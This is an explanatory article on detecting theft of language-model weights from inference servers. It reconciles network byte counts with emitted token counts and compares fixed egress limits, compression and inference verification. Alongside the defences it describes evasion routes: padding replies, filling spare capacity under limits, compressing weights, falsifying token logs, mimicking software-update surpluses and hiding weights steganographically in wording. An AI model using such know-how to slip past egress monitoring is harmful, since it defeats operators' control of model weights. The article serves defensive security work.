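# Comparing Network Bytes with Token Counts to Detect Theft of Model Weights from Inference Servers

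## What an inference server sends out and why the amount matters

A company that sells access to a large language model runs it on inference servers, machines that hold a copy of the model and use it to answer customers' requests. That copy consists mostly of model weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on other hardware without the company's safeguards and without having paid for the training.

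Security engineers use egress for any data that leaves a machine or a protected network, and exfiltration for data that someone removes without permission. Stolen weights sent over the network are both. An inference server should send out little besides the text it generates, so an operator can look for theft by comparing the amount of text, which the server's software counts, with the number of bytes sent, which network equipment counts. If more bytes leave than the text requires, the surplus might be weights. The reliability of this method depends on exactly what the server sends and who does the counting.

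### Weights, tokens and bytes

In mid-2025, the largest models had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Each weight usually takes up one or two bytes, sometimes half a byte, so a full set takes up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes). Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 each have 3 trillion weights. A commenter on Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) converts that to 1.5 TB at four bits per weight, or 3 TB at eight.

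The operator can encrypt this file while it sits in storage, but not while the model runs. The server produces a reply by multiplying the customer's input by the weights, layer after layer, and this arithmetic needs the actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for AI inference. Special hardware can isolate the program that does the arithmetic from everything else on the machine, but that program can still read the unencrypted weights. Anyone who controls the right software on an inference server can therefore take the weights.

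The model generates a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text so far.

Networks carry bytes, which are a different unit from tokens. Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings*, a lesson for beginners, writes the string "Hi!" as the numbers 72, 105 and 33, one per character. Those are also the bytes that a network would carry. A model might produce the same string as one token or as two, depending on its vocabulary. The token count alone therefore doesn't give the byte count, and someone has to measure the ratio of bytes to tokens.

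### One request, from prompt to reply

Arrangements differ between companies. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, has a publicly documented one that will serve as an example.

1. The customer's program, the client, sends the prompt over the internet to a gateway. In Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) this is an ordinary web request. The gateway is a separate machine between the customers and the inference servers, and it relays requests one way and responses the other.
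2. The gateway works out which pool of servers runs the model that the customer asked for. It then consults a component that Kubernetes' *Gateway API Inference Extension* calls the endpoint picker, which chooses one server from the pool using measurements such as whether a server already has part of the prompt in its cache.
3. The gateway forwards the prompt to the chosen inference server. Serving software there cuts the prompt into tokens, runs them all through the model together, and then generates the reply one token at a time.
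4. The serving software turns the new tokens back into text and sends the text to the gateway inside a wrapper, the structured data (field names, identifiers) that goes around each piece. For a streamed reply it sends a small piece every token or every few tokens, which is why chatbot answers seem to type themselves out.
5. The gateway passes the response on to the client. The documentation of agentgateway, an open-source gateway that follows the Kubernetes design, describes this return leg in the same way.

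A meter between the inference server and the gateway measures the server's egress, which happens at step 4. A meter on the line out of the building measures the data centre's egress, which happens at step 5. The two readings may differ because the gateway can repackage the data it relays.

A server doesn't have to send the prompt back, which keeps egress down because prompts are often much longer than replies. *Text compression can help secure model weights* includes a rough tally of data from about twenty people who work on AI safety, covering their use of models through programs and coding agents. The total was about 5 GB of egress a week and about twenty times as much incoming data. A server also sends data that no customer requested, such as monitoring data and the traffic of engineers who log in remotely. This should be small in total, but it counts toward the measured egress.

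### The threat

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker has taken over the software on the inference server. The attacker can read the weights and change any message the server sends. An accomplice outside can pose as a customer and choose the prompts, the settings and the number of requests. But all communication has to pass through the machine that relays requests and replies.

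That setup excludes physical theft, which a comparison of bytes with tokens can't detect either, because a disk carried out of the building adds nothing to the count of network bytes. The setup also excludes side channels, such as signalling through the timing of messages.

Within these limits, an attacker can get the weights out in two ways. The first is to send them as extra data, either over a separate connection or as padding on ordinary replies. A good enough count of the bytes leaving the server will include this data. The second is to encode the weights in the wording of the replies (steganography) without adding to their volume, so the byte and token counts can match perfectly even though weights are being stolen.

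### Why size helps the defender

Most secrets, such as a password list or a folder of emails, are small enough that a thief can send them out in seconds, and the upload is hard to notice among other traffic. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that model weights are an exception, and that their large size might make them much easier to secure than other files.

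One division gives the scale. Rinberg and colleagues use a model of 1 TB and an average message of 2 kilobytes as working figures:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,000 bytes = 500,000,000 replies

An attacker who wants the whole model has to move as much data as half a billion ordinary answers contain.

The amount of text an operator sends depends on how many answers it serves. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of one model. The commenter who worked out the Grok figures estimates 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, against models of 1 to 10 TB, so the ratio is about the same. Both estimates are outsiders' guesses from scattered public remarks, but they agree that a large provider's daily text is similar in size to its model.

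The defender's advantage shrinks as the attacker controls more servers. If 10,000 servers share 1 TB of daily text evenly, each sends about 100 megabytes, or 50,000 replies. If the attacker holds one server, 1 TB of weights amounts to 10,000 days of that server's normal output, about 27 years. Stealing them in a week would push the server to more than a thousand times its usual traffic, which almost any monitoring would catch. If the attacker holds all 10,000, each needs to send only 100 megabytes of the weights, which would double its traffic for one day. Rinberg and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they describe a leak that finishes before any human can step in.

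The attacker can also compress the weights first. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika found that compression designed for theft rather than fast inference could make the weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss. At that ratio, 1 TB of weights becomes 62.5 GB, the size of about 31 million replies, which the illustrative fleet sends in an hour and a half.

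The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, but a smaller one than the half-billion figure suggests, because it is enormous for one server and only modest for a whole fleet. Mainly, it gives the defender time. The more slowly the weights have to leave, the more likely someone is to notice, and a theft that takes a year or more may yield a model that nobody wants anymore.

### Two records that already exist

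Operators don't need to invent either of the counts. Both exist for other reasons, and different people look after them.

Network engineers can get byte counts from a router or a probe on a line. The device groups packets into flows, which are sets of packets that pass during a certain period and share properties such as source and destination address. It can record the total number of bytes in each flow without reading the traffic, so it can measure encrypted traffic too. *Requirements for IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX)* (Quittek, Zseby and colleagues, 2004) lists the uses that a common format for these records would have to support. They include billing by volume, network planning and attack detection, so looking for intruders in byte counts is an old idea.

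IPFIX records are sometimes lost. *IPFIX Applicability* (Zseby, 2009) recommends them for trend analysis, capacity planning, auditing and billing that can tolerate some loss, but warns against them where accounting must be fully reliable. Every lost record makes egress look smaller than it was, which could hide a theft of weights.

The token count comes from the serving software. vLLM's *Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used open-source serving program, describes a running total of generated tokens that only rises until a server restart resets it to zero. A separate monitoring system reads the total at intervals, perhaps every second, and plots it. The stated purposes are monitoring and capacity planning, which means tracking how busy the servers are and deciding when to add more. vLLM can also record the size of the web responses it sends. Because that figure covers only what vLLM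 itself sent, it would miss a second program copying the weights to an outside address. A meter on the network line would count the bytes from both programs.

Companies also bill customers by the token, so they have good reason to keep careful records of token counts. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Claude Sonnet 5 model, and its *Usage Cost API* lets a customer break usage down by model and by minute, hour or day. But these records don't measure the bytes sent over the network. Anthropic's *Method* page for the usage field in its Ruby library explains that the model's output goes through a parsing stage before it becomes a response, and that the output token count will be above zero even when the customer receives an empty string.

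Three quantities therefore need separate names. Generated tokens are those the model produced, emitted tokens are those the server sent, and billed tokens are those that appear on the invoice. Only emitted tokens account for text bytes on the network, but most of the counters that operators already keep measure generated or billed tokens.

Recording network bytes and recording token counts are both documented practices, but no operator appears to have published an account of comparing the two to detect theft of model weights.

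### Three views of the comparison

One view is that a fixed limit on bytes is enough without a token count. If the operator caps egress so tightly that the weights would take months to leave, the content of the bytes matters little. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* reported in May 2025 that the company had put preliminary controls of this kind in place.

A second view is that the operator should check the bytes a server sends against the amount expected from the tokens it emits. A fixed limit has to be high enough for the busiest hour, so a thief can send weights in quieter hours without exceeding it. The expected amount would rise and fall with the real traffic.

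The third view is that the tokens themselves need checking, because an attacker who hides weights in the wording of replies sends no more bytes than the token count would explain. Its supporters propose inference verification, in which a trusted machine re-runs a sample of logged requests and checks that the model would have produced the tokens the server sent.

Some of the disagreement is about how consistently tokens convert to bytes. Reconciliation gives a much tighter check than any fixed limit if the ratio is stable. But if the ratio varies with language, wrapper and compression, the expected figure needs a wide margin, and a thief can hide data in that margin as easily as in the slack under a limit. The disagreement also depends on how small a leak is worth catching. An operator who is satisfied with slowing a theft to several months can ignore excess bytes that would alarm one who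 fears a patient attacker on thousands of servers at once.

The token counter usually runs on the inference server, which the attacker is assumed to control. An attacker who can inflate the token count can make it account for the extra bytes, without hiding any network traffic.

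## The view that a fixed limit on bytes is enough

An operator who can't trust the token count can do without it. Under an egress limit, a device on the line out of the inference servers lets a set number of bytes through per day and blocks the rest. The shortest possible theft is then a matter of division:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ egress limit

If the weights take up 1 TB and the limit is 100 GB a day, sending all of them out over that connection takes at least ten days.

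A fixed limit on bytes slows theft whatever the bytes contain, even if the thief hides weights in the wording of replies. The operator doesn't have to predict how much traffic a given amount of text should cause. The limit holds even if the attacker controls every program on the inference server, as long as they can't control the device that enforces it. Roy Rinberg, replying to comments on *Text compression can help secure model weights*, said this device could be fewer than 200 lines of code, or just the width of a wire, and argued that engineers can easily confirm that something so small works properly.

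A fixed limit has to let customers' replies through. If a service sends 1 TB of replies a day, the limit must be at least 1 TB a day, and an attacker could copy out a 1 TB model in that time. Whether a limit alone is enough therefore depends on how large the model is compared with the service's daily output.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his February 2024 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that everything a model sends out over its whole working life might total less than the size of its weights. If so, the operator could cap total uploads at the size of that output, and even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers couldn't get the whole model out.

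Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a company that needed more output would do better to spend more on training. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and training text, suggest training on about 20 tokens for each weight. At roughly 2 bytes per token, a model that generates exactly as many tokens as it trained on therefore produces about 40 bytes of text per weight. A weight takes up only one or two bytes, so the text has to shrink a great deal before the limit can work.

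Greenblatt worked through an example for GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model. He took GPT-4's weights as 1 TB and assumed that each new generation would be ten times larger, which gives 100 TB (1e14 bytes) for GPT-6. For the output, he imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8e14 tokens in all. The same arithmetic gives very different answers depending on how tightly the text can be packed:

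| Size of each token when sent | Total output | Compared with 100 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes (uncompressed) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | One-tenth as large |

Greenblatt used 0.1 bits per token and called that figure optimistic. His colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea by training a small model to imitate a larger model's answers and measuring how well it predicted new answers. The answers compressed to less than 1 bit per token, but 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write more predictably.

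Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply ensure that a thief had to get past the data centre's physical security. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing replies and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said he was not a security expert and had spent perhaps 30 to 50 hours on the subject.

Output seems to have grown about as fast as Greenblatt guessed, and model weights much more slowly. His second estimate of GPT-6's output, extrapolated from a remark by Sam Altman, was 2e14 tokens in six months. A commenter on *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that OpenAI's API handled about 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those were output, the API would produce about 1.6e14 output tokens in six months at that rate, spread over all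 the models it offered. The commenter puts the largest models of early 2026 at 1 to 10 TB, compared with 100 TB in Greenblatt's example.

### Making the replies smaller

The compression scheme in the Redwood Research proposal needs two data centres with the egress limit between them. The outer one serves customers and holds a weaker model, perhaps an older one, whose loss the company could tolerate. The inner one holds the valuable model and also runs a copy of the weaker one.

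When the strong model has written a reply, the weaker model goes through it and computes, at each step, how probable the next token was. A method called arithmetic coding then stores each token in a number of bits that depends on this probability:

bits for a token = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

A token to which the weaker model assigned a 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits to encode, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. The outer data centre already has the prompt, so it runs the same weaker model on it, gets the same probabilities and recovers the text exactly.

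*Text compression can help secure model weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger, Carlini and Warr, measures how well language models compress two large collections of real chatbot conversations. A small open model, Mistral-7B, reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size. The researchers then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model in a subject such as medicine or mathematics, which lowered the ratio to 0.09. A live service would have to pick an adapter before seeing the reply. When software chose it from the prompt alone, the ratio was still 0.10.

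They translated these ratios into time using the example of a 1 TB model that sends 1 TB of text a day under a limit set to match. To steal the weights, a thief who used the whole allowance would need one day without compression, about five days with the plain model and about ten with adapters.

Ten days is a meaningful improvement over one, but much less than Greenblatt hoped for. At 2 bytes per token, a ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, fourteen times his optimistic figure. Roger's earlier test did slightly better, but its problem was easier because the larger model always chose its most probable token.

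Smaller ratios are possible if the customer doesn't need the exact wording. For mathematics and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible again roughly doubled the time needed to steal the model, to about 20 days. The researchers also tried a version of Twenty Questions, in which a weaker model (Claude Haiku) attempts a problem, asks a stronger one (Claude Opus) ten yes/no questions about its attempt, and revises its answer. Only the ten answers, one bit each, count against the limit, compared with roughly 18,000 bits for a typical full Opus reply to a competition mathematics problem. The researchers estimate that stealing the model would take 250 days if this method always worked. But it closed only 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones, and they don't consider it ready for use.

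An operator can also send less data. Greenblatt suggested keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside, along with any drafts the system rejects. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a building next to the servers, with its own limit on outgoing data.

### When the output is as large as the weights

The main problem with this view is that a large provider's daily output is probably about as large as its model. The commenter's estimate of 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day starts from Google's total of about a quadrillion tokens processed a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those tokens were output, at two bytes each, they would come to 200 TB a month, or about 7 TB a day. Split across ten data centres, that is 700 GB a day each. Google's total had doubled in the previous two months, and eight more months of growth at that pace would bring each data centre to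 about 11 TB a day. The number of data centres and the continued doubling are guesses.

The 1 TB a day that *Text compression can help secure model weights* assumes for OpenAI is no more certain. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. The error has little effect on the final estimate because the post also assumes that half the tokens are output, whereas the commenter's figure is 10%. Using 10% and the post's guess that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter gives 0.8 TB a day.

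If these estimates are roughly right, a busy public service cannot meet Greenblatt's original goal. A 1 TB model that sends 1 TB of text a day sends 365 TB in a year. Compressing that text to 0.09 of its original size leaves about 33 TB, enough to hold the weights 33 times. Weights can also be compressed, and the sixteenfold reduction that Brown and Mazeika reported would cut a ten-day theft to about 15 hours.

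A fixed limit protects small sets of weights even less. In the post's example, a company runs a public model with a private 100 MB adapter. If its staff receive 1 GB of output a day, a limit set at that rate would let an attacker send out the whole adapter in 2.4 hours.

Supporters of limits reply that these are worst cases. A thief who uses the entire allowance leaves no room for real replies, and one commenter doubted that 24 hours of failed requests to OpenAI would go unnoticed. Rinberg agreed that such a takeover was unlikely and suggested scaling the result, so that an attacker who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. Greenblatt similarly argued that if hiding weights in genuine replies made them worse, the customers reading them would notice. He also suggested regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, but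 a thief who collects the weights piece by piece gets pieces that no longer fit together, and has to undo each shuffle or send more data.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the limit depend on more assumptions. The division at the start of this section assumed nothing about the attacker's behaviour. An estimate that the attacker can use only 10% of the traffic depends on customers complaining and staff investigating. It also depends on how closely the limit fits the traffic, because an attacker can fill any unused capacity without displacing responses to customers. Rinberg accepted that a real limit needs a buffer for busy periods, and pointed to rate limiters that allow short bursts but enforce a hard cap over a longer period, such as a day.

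Rinberg himself treats the limit as a backstop. In his account, it slows a theft that would otherwise finish before anyone could react, so that it takes days or weeks, but monitoring and incident response still have to detect and stop it.

### Limits in practice and in standards

Anthropic has adopted limits in this supporting role. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress bandwidth controls, introduced with Claude Opus 4, around the systems that hold model weights. Anthropic called these controls more experimental than the other measures it described, most of which were established practice elsewhere. Its security systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't that low yet. It also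 saw them as a step toward possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. To limit the traffic, engineers first had to find out what was leaving and why, and Anthropic credits this work with improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists egress controls first among ten notable measures. It claims only that the controls make moving "multi-terabyte model weights" out slower and easier to detect. The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long moving the weights would take. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's next report again listed ten controls, including egress limits, and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which.

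Both reports exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods from the threats these protections are meant to stop. The exclusion matters for a hard limit on bytes because such a limit is most valuable against an attacker who has defeated every other defense.

The SL5 standard, a set of proposed security requirements for highly capable models, relies on limits much more heavily. It builds on the numbered controls of NIST, the US standards institute. Under control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*, the weights stay in an isolated zone called a Weight Enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The limit is supposed to work even if nobody detects the theft. Greenblatt had proposed something similar, with cables that physically can't carry more than a set rate and optical splitters that feed several independent meters. The control doesn't specify a rate, so organisations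 choose one low enough to make theft infeasible on a timescale that matters to them, given the size of the model and the attackers they expect. They are also supposed to monitor traffic and look for steganography, with the hardware limit as the last resort.

The guidance explicitly applies only where the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, organisations need other controls. By the estimates above, a large public chatbot service doesn't meet this condition. But an SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so the limit may only have to accommodate a company's own staff.

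Rinberg tallied the traffic of roughly twenty AI safety workers, who together received about 5 GB of output a week. If a 1 TB model served only that group, under a limit that matched their use, stealing it would take almost four years. With a thousand such users and a limit raised to match, it would take four weeks. The operator could lengthen that time by processing more of the output inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's reasoning from each reply or sending out only the combined results of an experiment.

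## The view that bytes should be reconciled with tokens

Demand for a public chatbot varies during the day, but a fixed limit on bytes has to stay above peak traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the research paper behind the post on text compression, notes that a strict limit can harm legitimate users. Whenever traffic is below its peak, an attacker can use the spare capacity under the limit to send out weights.

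The case for reconciliation is that tying the host's byte allowance to the tokens it actually sends would remove most of this room for smuggling out weights, because the allowance would shrink when the host sends fewer tokens.

### The room under a limit

An invented host shows how large the room can be. Suppose it emits 10,000 tokens a second on average, or 864 million a day, and each token becomes 4 bytes of text inside its own 250-byte wrapper. (The traffic estimates above used 2 bytes per token. That is about enough to store a token's number in the vocabulary, but spelling the token out as text usually takes more.) The replies come to:

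864,000,000 × (4 + 250) bytes = 219.5 GB a day

Only 3.5 GB of that is text.

Suppose that the host's busiest rate is twice its average and the operator sets the limit at that busiest rate. The limit allows 439 GB a day. An attacker who keeps traffic at the limit all day can send 219.5 GB of weights on top of the genuine replies, so stealing 1 TB takes about four and a half days. Under reconciliation, each hour's allowance is the number of bytes that hour's tokens require, plus a margin for error. If the operator can predict the bytes to within 5%, an attacker can hide about 11 GB a day, and stealing 1 TB takes three months.

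The commenter on *Text compression can help secure model weights* who doubted that a day of failed requests would go unnoticed also objected to the post's arithmetic, which divides the model's size by the whole egress limit. The commenter argued that how much egress an attacker can use without getting caught depends on the buffer, meaning how far the limit is set above normal traffic to absorb spikes, and on how long an obvious attack can continue before someone stops it.

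Rinberg agreed. He expected the buffer to leave his estimates in the same order of magnitude, but said he doesn't work at a lab and had no real figures. A factor of two hardly matters for the worst-case bound on theft that he wanted, but it greatly helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a limit at twice the normal traffic leaves room for as much stolen data as the host sends in genuine replies.

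The token bucket is one of the burst-tolerant rate limiters that Rinberg suggested. Its "tokens" are permits to send data, not units of text. The bucket gains permits at a steady rate, loses one for each byte sent, and discards any that arrive when it is full. A host can save permits in quiet periods and use them in a burst, so the operator can set the steady rate near a day's average instead of its peak. This removes most of the spare capacity created by the difference between quiet and busy hours. The rate must still accommodate the busiest day of the year. If that day carries one and a half times the ordinary traffic, the example host has about 110 GB to spare on an ordinary day.

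Compression makes all of these figures worse for the defender. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times. The lower figure comes from a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression and retraining. The higher one is less certain. It rests on how closely compressed weights from larger models match the originals, and the researchers didn't run full evaluations on the largest. For the example host, the time needed to send a 1 TB model without exceeding the allowance would be:

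| What the thief sends | Limit set at the peak rate | Token bucket set for the busiest day | Tokens plus 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 4.6 days | 9 days | 91 days |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 7 hours | 14 hours | 6 days |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 22 hours |

Reconciliation is ten to twenty times better than either limit here, but that advantage depends entirely on the 5% figure. If the figure were 50%, reconciliation would do no better than the token bucket.

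Rinberg relies on monitoring and response to lengthen a theft from days or weeks to perhaps two years, by which time newer models have overtaken the stolen one. Reconciliation, a form of monitoring, lengthens the theft in the example, but to less than two years. To make the theft of an uncompressed model take two years, the operator would have to predict byte counts to within about 0.6%.

Extra days also help only if somebody is likely to catch the thief during them. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection. They assume that attackers keep p down to about 0.1%. At that rate, a thief who stays inside the 5% margin for 91 days has a 91% chance of success. If the operator's other monitoring raised p to 2%, that chance would fall to 16%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how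 greater activity by the attacker might raise the risk of detection. Reconciliation would create that link, because the next comparison would reveal a thief who sent more than the margin allows.

### The balance

The comparison comes down to one subtraction:

surplus = measured bytes − (text bytes + wrapper bytes + transport overhead + permitted non-token traffic)

The items in brackets add up to the expected bytes, and they must cover the same host and period as the measurement.

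- Measured bytes are everything that a meter on the network counts on its way out of the host. A large model often runs on several machines that pass intermediate results to one another, and the meter then has to sit outside the whole group.
- Text bytes are what the emitted tokens, not the generated ones, take up as text.
- Wrapper bytes depend on the number of pieces the host sends, not the number of tokens. If the example host put five tokens in each piece, its wrappers would shrink from 216 GB a day to 43 GB, so the operator has to log pieces as well as tokens.
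- Transport overhead is what the networking and encryption software adds to deliver the response, such as addresses and sequence numbers, along with second copies of any packets that get lost.
- Permitted non-token traffic is everything else that the operator has approved, such as monitoring data and engineers' remote logins.

The last item needs the most discipline, because the operator can't predict it from token counts and a generous allowance would bring back the unused room. Two controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, would help. One, which covers outside telecommunications services, requires organisations to record each exception to their traffic policy, along with the business need and its expected duration, and to remove exceptions that are no longer needed. The other routes administrators' network access through a dedicated interface, which the operator could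 meter separately.

Images and sound are also hard to reconcile with token counts. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives about 30 kilobytes of text a day and that a single image takes up 1.5 megabytes, fifty times as much. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that assemble the final output for users. The language model's servers would then also have little to send except text.

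The example host's expected payload of 219.5 GB includes only the text and wrapper inside each response. Suppose the operator subtracts transport overhead and permitted traffic from the meter's reading, and 225 GB remains for the day. About 5.5 GB is then unexplained, which is 2.5% of the expected payload but more than all the text the host sent.

### From two counts to an alert

A reconciliation system would repeat the following steps all day.

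1. It closes a time window, perhaps a minute long, on both counts. Some replies straddle the boundary. If the serving software logs a reply's tokens only when the reply finishes, the bytes may fall in one window and the tokens in the next, which produces a false surplus followed by a false deficit. With replies that take 30 seconds to stream, about 38 MB of the example host's traffic is in this state at any moment. That is a quarter of a minute's traffic but less than 0.02% of a day's. Red Hat lists, among vLLM's measurements, the time each request takes from start to finish, which would help the operator decide how long to wait for stragglers.
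2. It matches each outgoing response to a request that the gateway forwarded and to a record of emitted tokens. Data that answers no request fails at this step, before any arithmetic, unless it is on the list of permitted traffic.
3. It computes the expected bytes for each matched response from the tokens, the pieces and the wrapper size for that type of response. It then adds the transport overhead and the permitted traffic for the window.
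4. It subtracts the expected bytes from the measured bytes and keeps running totals for the hour, the day and the month. Boundary errors cancel out over time, whereas a steady leak adds up.
5. If the surplus passes a threshold, it alerts a person, slows the host's connection, or both.

The system can raise an alert only after a window closes, when the data has already left. With the limit at twice the average rate, an attacker on the example host could send 152 MB of weights in the minute before the first comparison, which is too little to matter much. If the system compared the counts only once a day, the attacker could send a 62.5 GB compressed model well before the comparison. The operator therefore needs short windows to catch fast thefts and running totals over long periods to catch slow ones.

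An operator could act sooner by throttling traffic with a token bucket adapted so that permits arrive with each emitted token instead of at a steady rate. In the example, each token would release permits for 254 bytes, plus the margin. The limit would then rise and fall with the traffic, but it would be only as trustworthy as the token count.

Reconciliation lacks the simplicity that Rinberg valued in a fixed limit. It depends on logs, wrapper sizes and a list of exceptions, and any software release can change them. This is a good reason to keep a fixed limit as well, since the limit would still apply if reconciliation broke down or an attacker defeated it.

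The operator also has to decide what the throttle should do when token records go missing. A NIST control requires that the failure of a boundary device not let information out without permission. If the operator applied that rule strictly here, a lost log file would cut off paying customers. Falling back to the fixed limit and raising an alert would be less drastic, but it would give an attacker a reason to make records disappear.

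### Reading a surplus or a deficit

A surplus of bytes shows that the operator's records don't account for everything that left the host. The cause may be theft or an error in the records, so the operator still has to investigate, as a shopkeeper would if the till didn't match the receipts.

The 5.5 GB in the example comes to 6.4 bytes per token. A software update that lengthened the wrapper by six or seven characters would explain nearly all of it. A new monitoring job that nobody added to the list of permitted traffic might also explain it. Changes like these are routine, so most alerts will probably have innocent causes.

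The pattern of the surplus helps identify its cause. An update should produce a surplus that begins when engineers install it, grows with the number of pieces and appears on every host with the new version. Weights sent over a separate connection would show up at one destination, and padding meant for an accomplice might show up in one customer's responses. A careful attacker could imitate an update by spreading the padding over all responses. With 500-token replies, that would add about 3,200 bytes to responses that are already 127,000 bytes long. Someone would then have to inspect the extra bytes in a few responses.

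Investigators can't wait long, because an attacker copying out 5.5 GB a day would need 180 days to steal an uncompressed 1 TB model but only 11 days if it were compressed sixteenfold.

Operators have reason to investigate a deficit, where fewer bytes leave than expected from the token count, because the error that causes it can conceal a theft. A deficit can arise when the token log includes tokens that the host never sent, when the software compresses responses, or when the meter loses records. Each of these makes the expected figure too high or the measured figure too low.

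Suppose that 3% of the tokens in the example host's log are never sent because customers often disconnect early. The genuine payload is then 212.9 GB instead of the 219.5 GB implied by the log. If an attacker adds 5.5 GB of weights, the measured payload rises to 218.4 GB, and the balance still shows a deficit of about 1 GB. An attacker who can falsify the token log can create the same kind of shortfall deliberately. The operator should investigate deficits as well as surpluses, and compare individual responses as well as totals, so that a shortfall in one place can't cancel an excess in another.

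### Precedents

Comparing traffic with what an operator expects is standard security advice. NIST SP 800-53 lists traffic profile analysis "to detect deviations from the volume and types of traffic expected" as one way to meet control SC-7(10), *Prevent Exfiltration*. The list is guidance, and each organisation decides how to work out the expected volume. The control itself also calls for regular exfiltration tests. On the example host, a tester could send 5 GB of random data past the meter and check that the surplus rose by 5 GB.

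A forecast of network volume based on emitted tokens follows the work that the host did, so it avoids two mistakes that a forecast based on past traffic, such as the usual level for a Tuesday afternoon, would make. The forecast based on past traffic would raise a false alarm when a new product doubled the traffic overnight. It would also miss a thief who topped up the traffic to its usual level on a quiet public holiday.

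Brown and colleagues argue that traffic from inference servers should be much easier to check than that of an ordinary office network, because the servers do a single job and send their output in a consistent format. But they warn that the load on these servers varies widely, and that normal swings could obscure an attack. Counting tokens accounts for changes in demand, since more replies mean more tokens, but not for variation in the number of bytes per token, which determines how much stolen data a thief could hide in the traffic.

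Published security rules for AI systems come close to calling for bytes to be reconciled with tokens, but stop short of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends "bandwidth accounting and monitoring" and traffic profile analysis alongside its hardware limit, but doesn't describe reconciling bytes with tokens. Elastic, which sells security software, has a detection rule called *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* that runs every ten minutes over the previous hour of records. The rule's description covers unauthorised requests, odd access patterns and unusually large transfers, but doesn't mention token counts. Anthropic's public account of its egress controls refers to unusual bandwidth use but doesn't explain how the company defines unusual. NIST published a concept paper on adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems in August 2025 and was still collecting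 comments on an early outline in February 2026.

No laboratory, vendor or standards body appears to have published a method for predicting a host's bytes from the tokens it emits and investigating any difference from the measured bytes. Byte meters, token counters and traffic profiling are documented practices. The balance equation and the five steps illustrate how an operator could combine them. Nobody has published error rates from a live service.

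## The view that the tokens themselves must be verified

A byte balance measures only how much data a host sends, so it can't detect weights hidden in the wording of replies. If an attacker on the example host changes some of the words but keeps every reply the same size, the metered bytes match the number calculated from the token log and the surplus is zero.

Inference verification addresses this gap by checking the tokens themselves. The more stolen data an attacker can encode in the wording of a reply, the more the gap matters.

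### How much data a token can carry

If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, choosing one of them can convey at most

log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits

or slightly more than two bytes. On the example host that comes to 1.9 GB a day, which is less than the 11 GB an attacker could hide in a 5% error margin on the byte count. The danger is greater across a whole service. One that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 bytes per token, emits 500 billion tokens, enough to carry a 1 TB model in under a day.

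An attacker who used all 17.6 bits would be sending gibberish, which even a filter that takes little compute would detect. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Adam Karvonen (2024) proposed having a small language model read all outgoing text and flag anything it rated as improbable. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If the operator let 100 MB of flagged text through each day, an attacker would still need 20,000 days to send out a 2 TB model that way.

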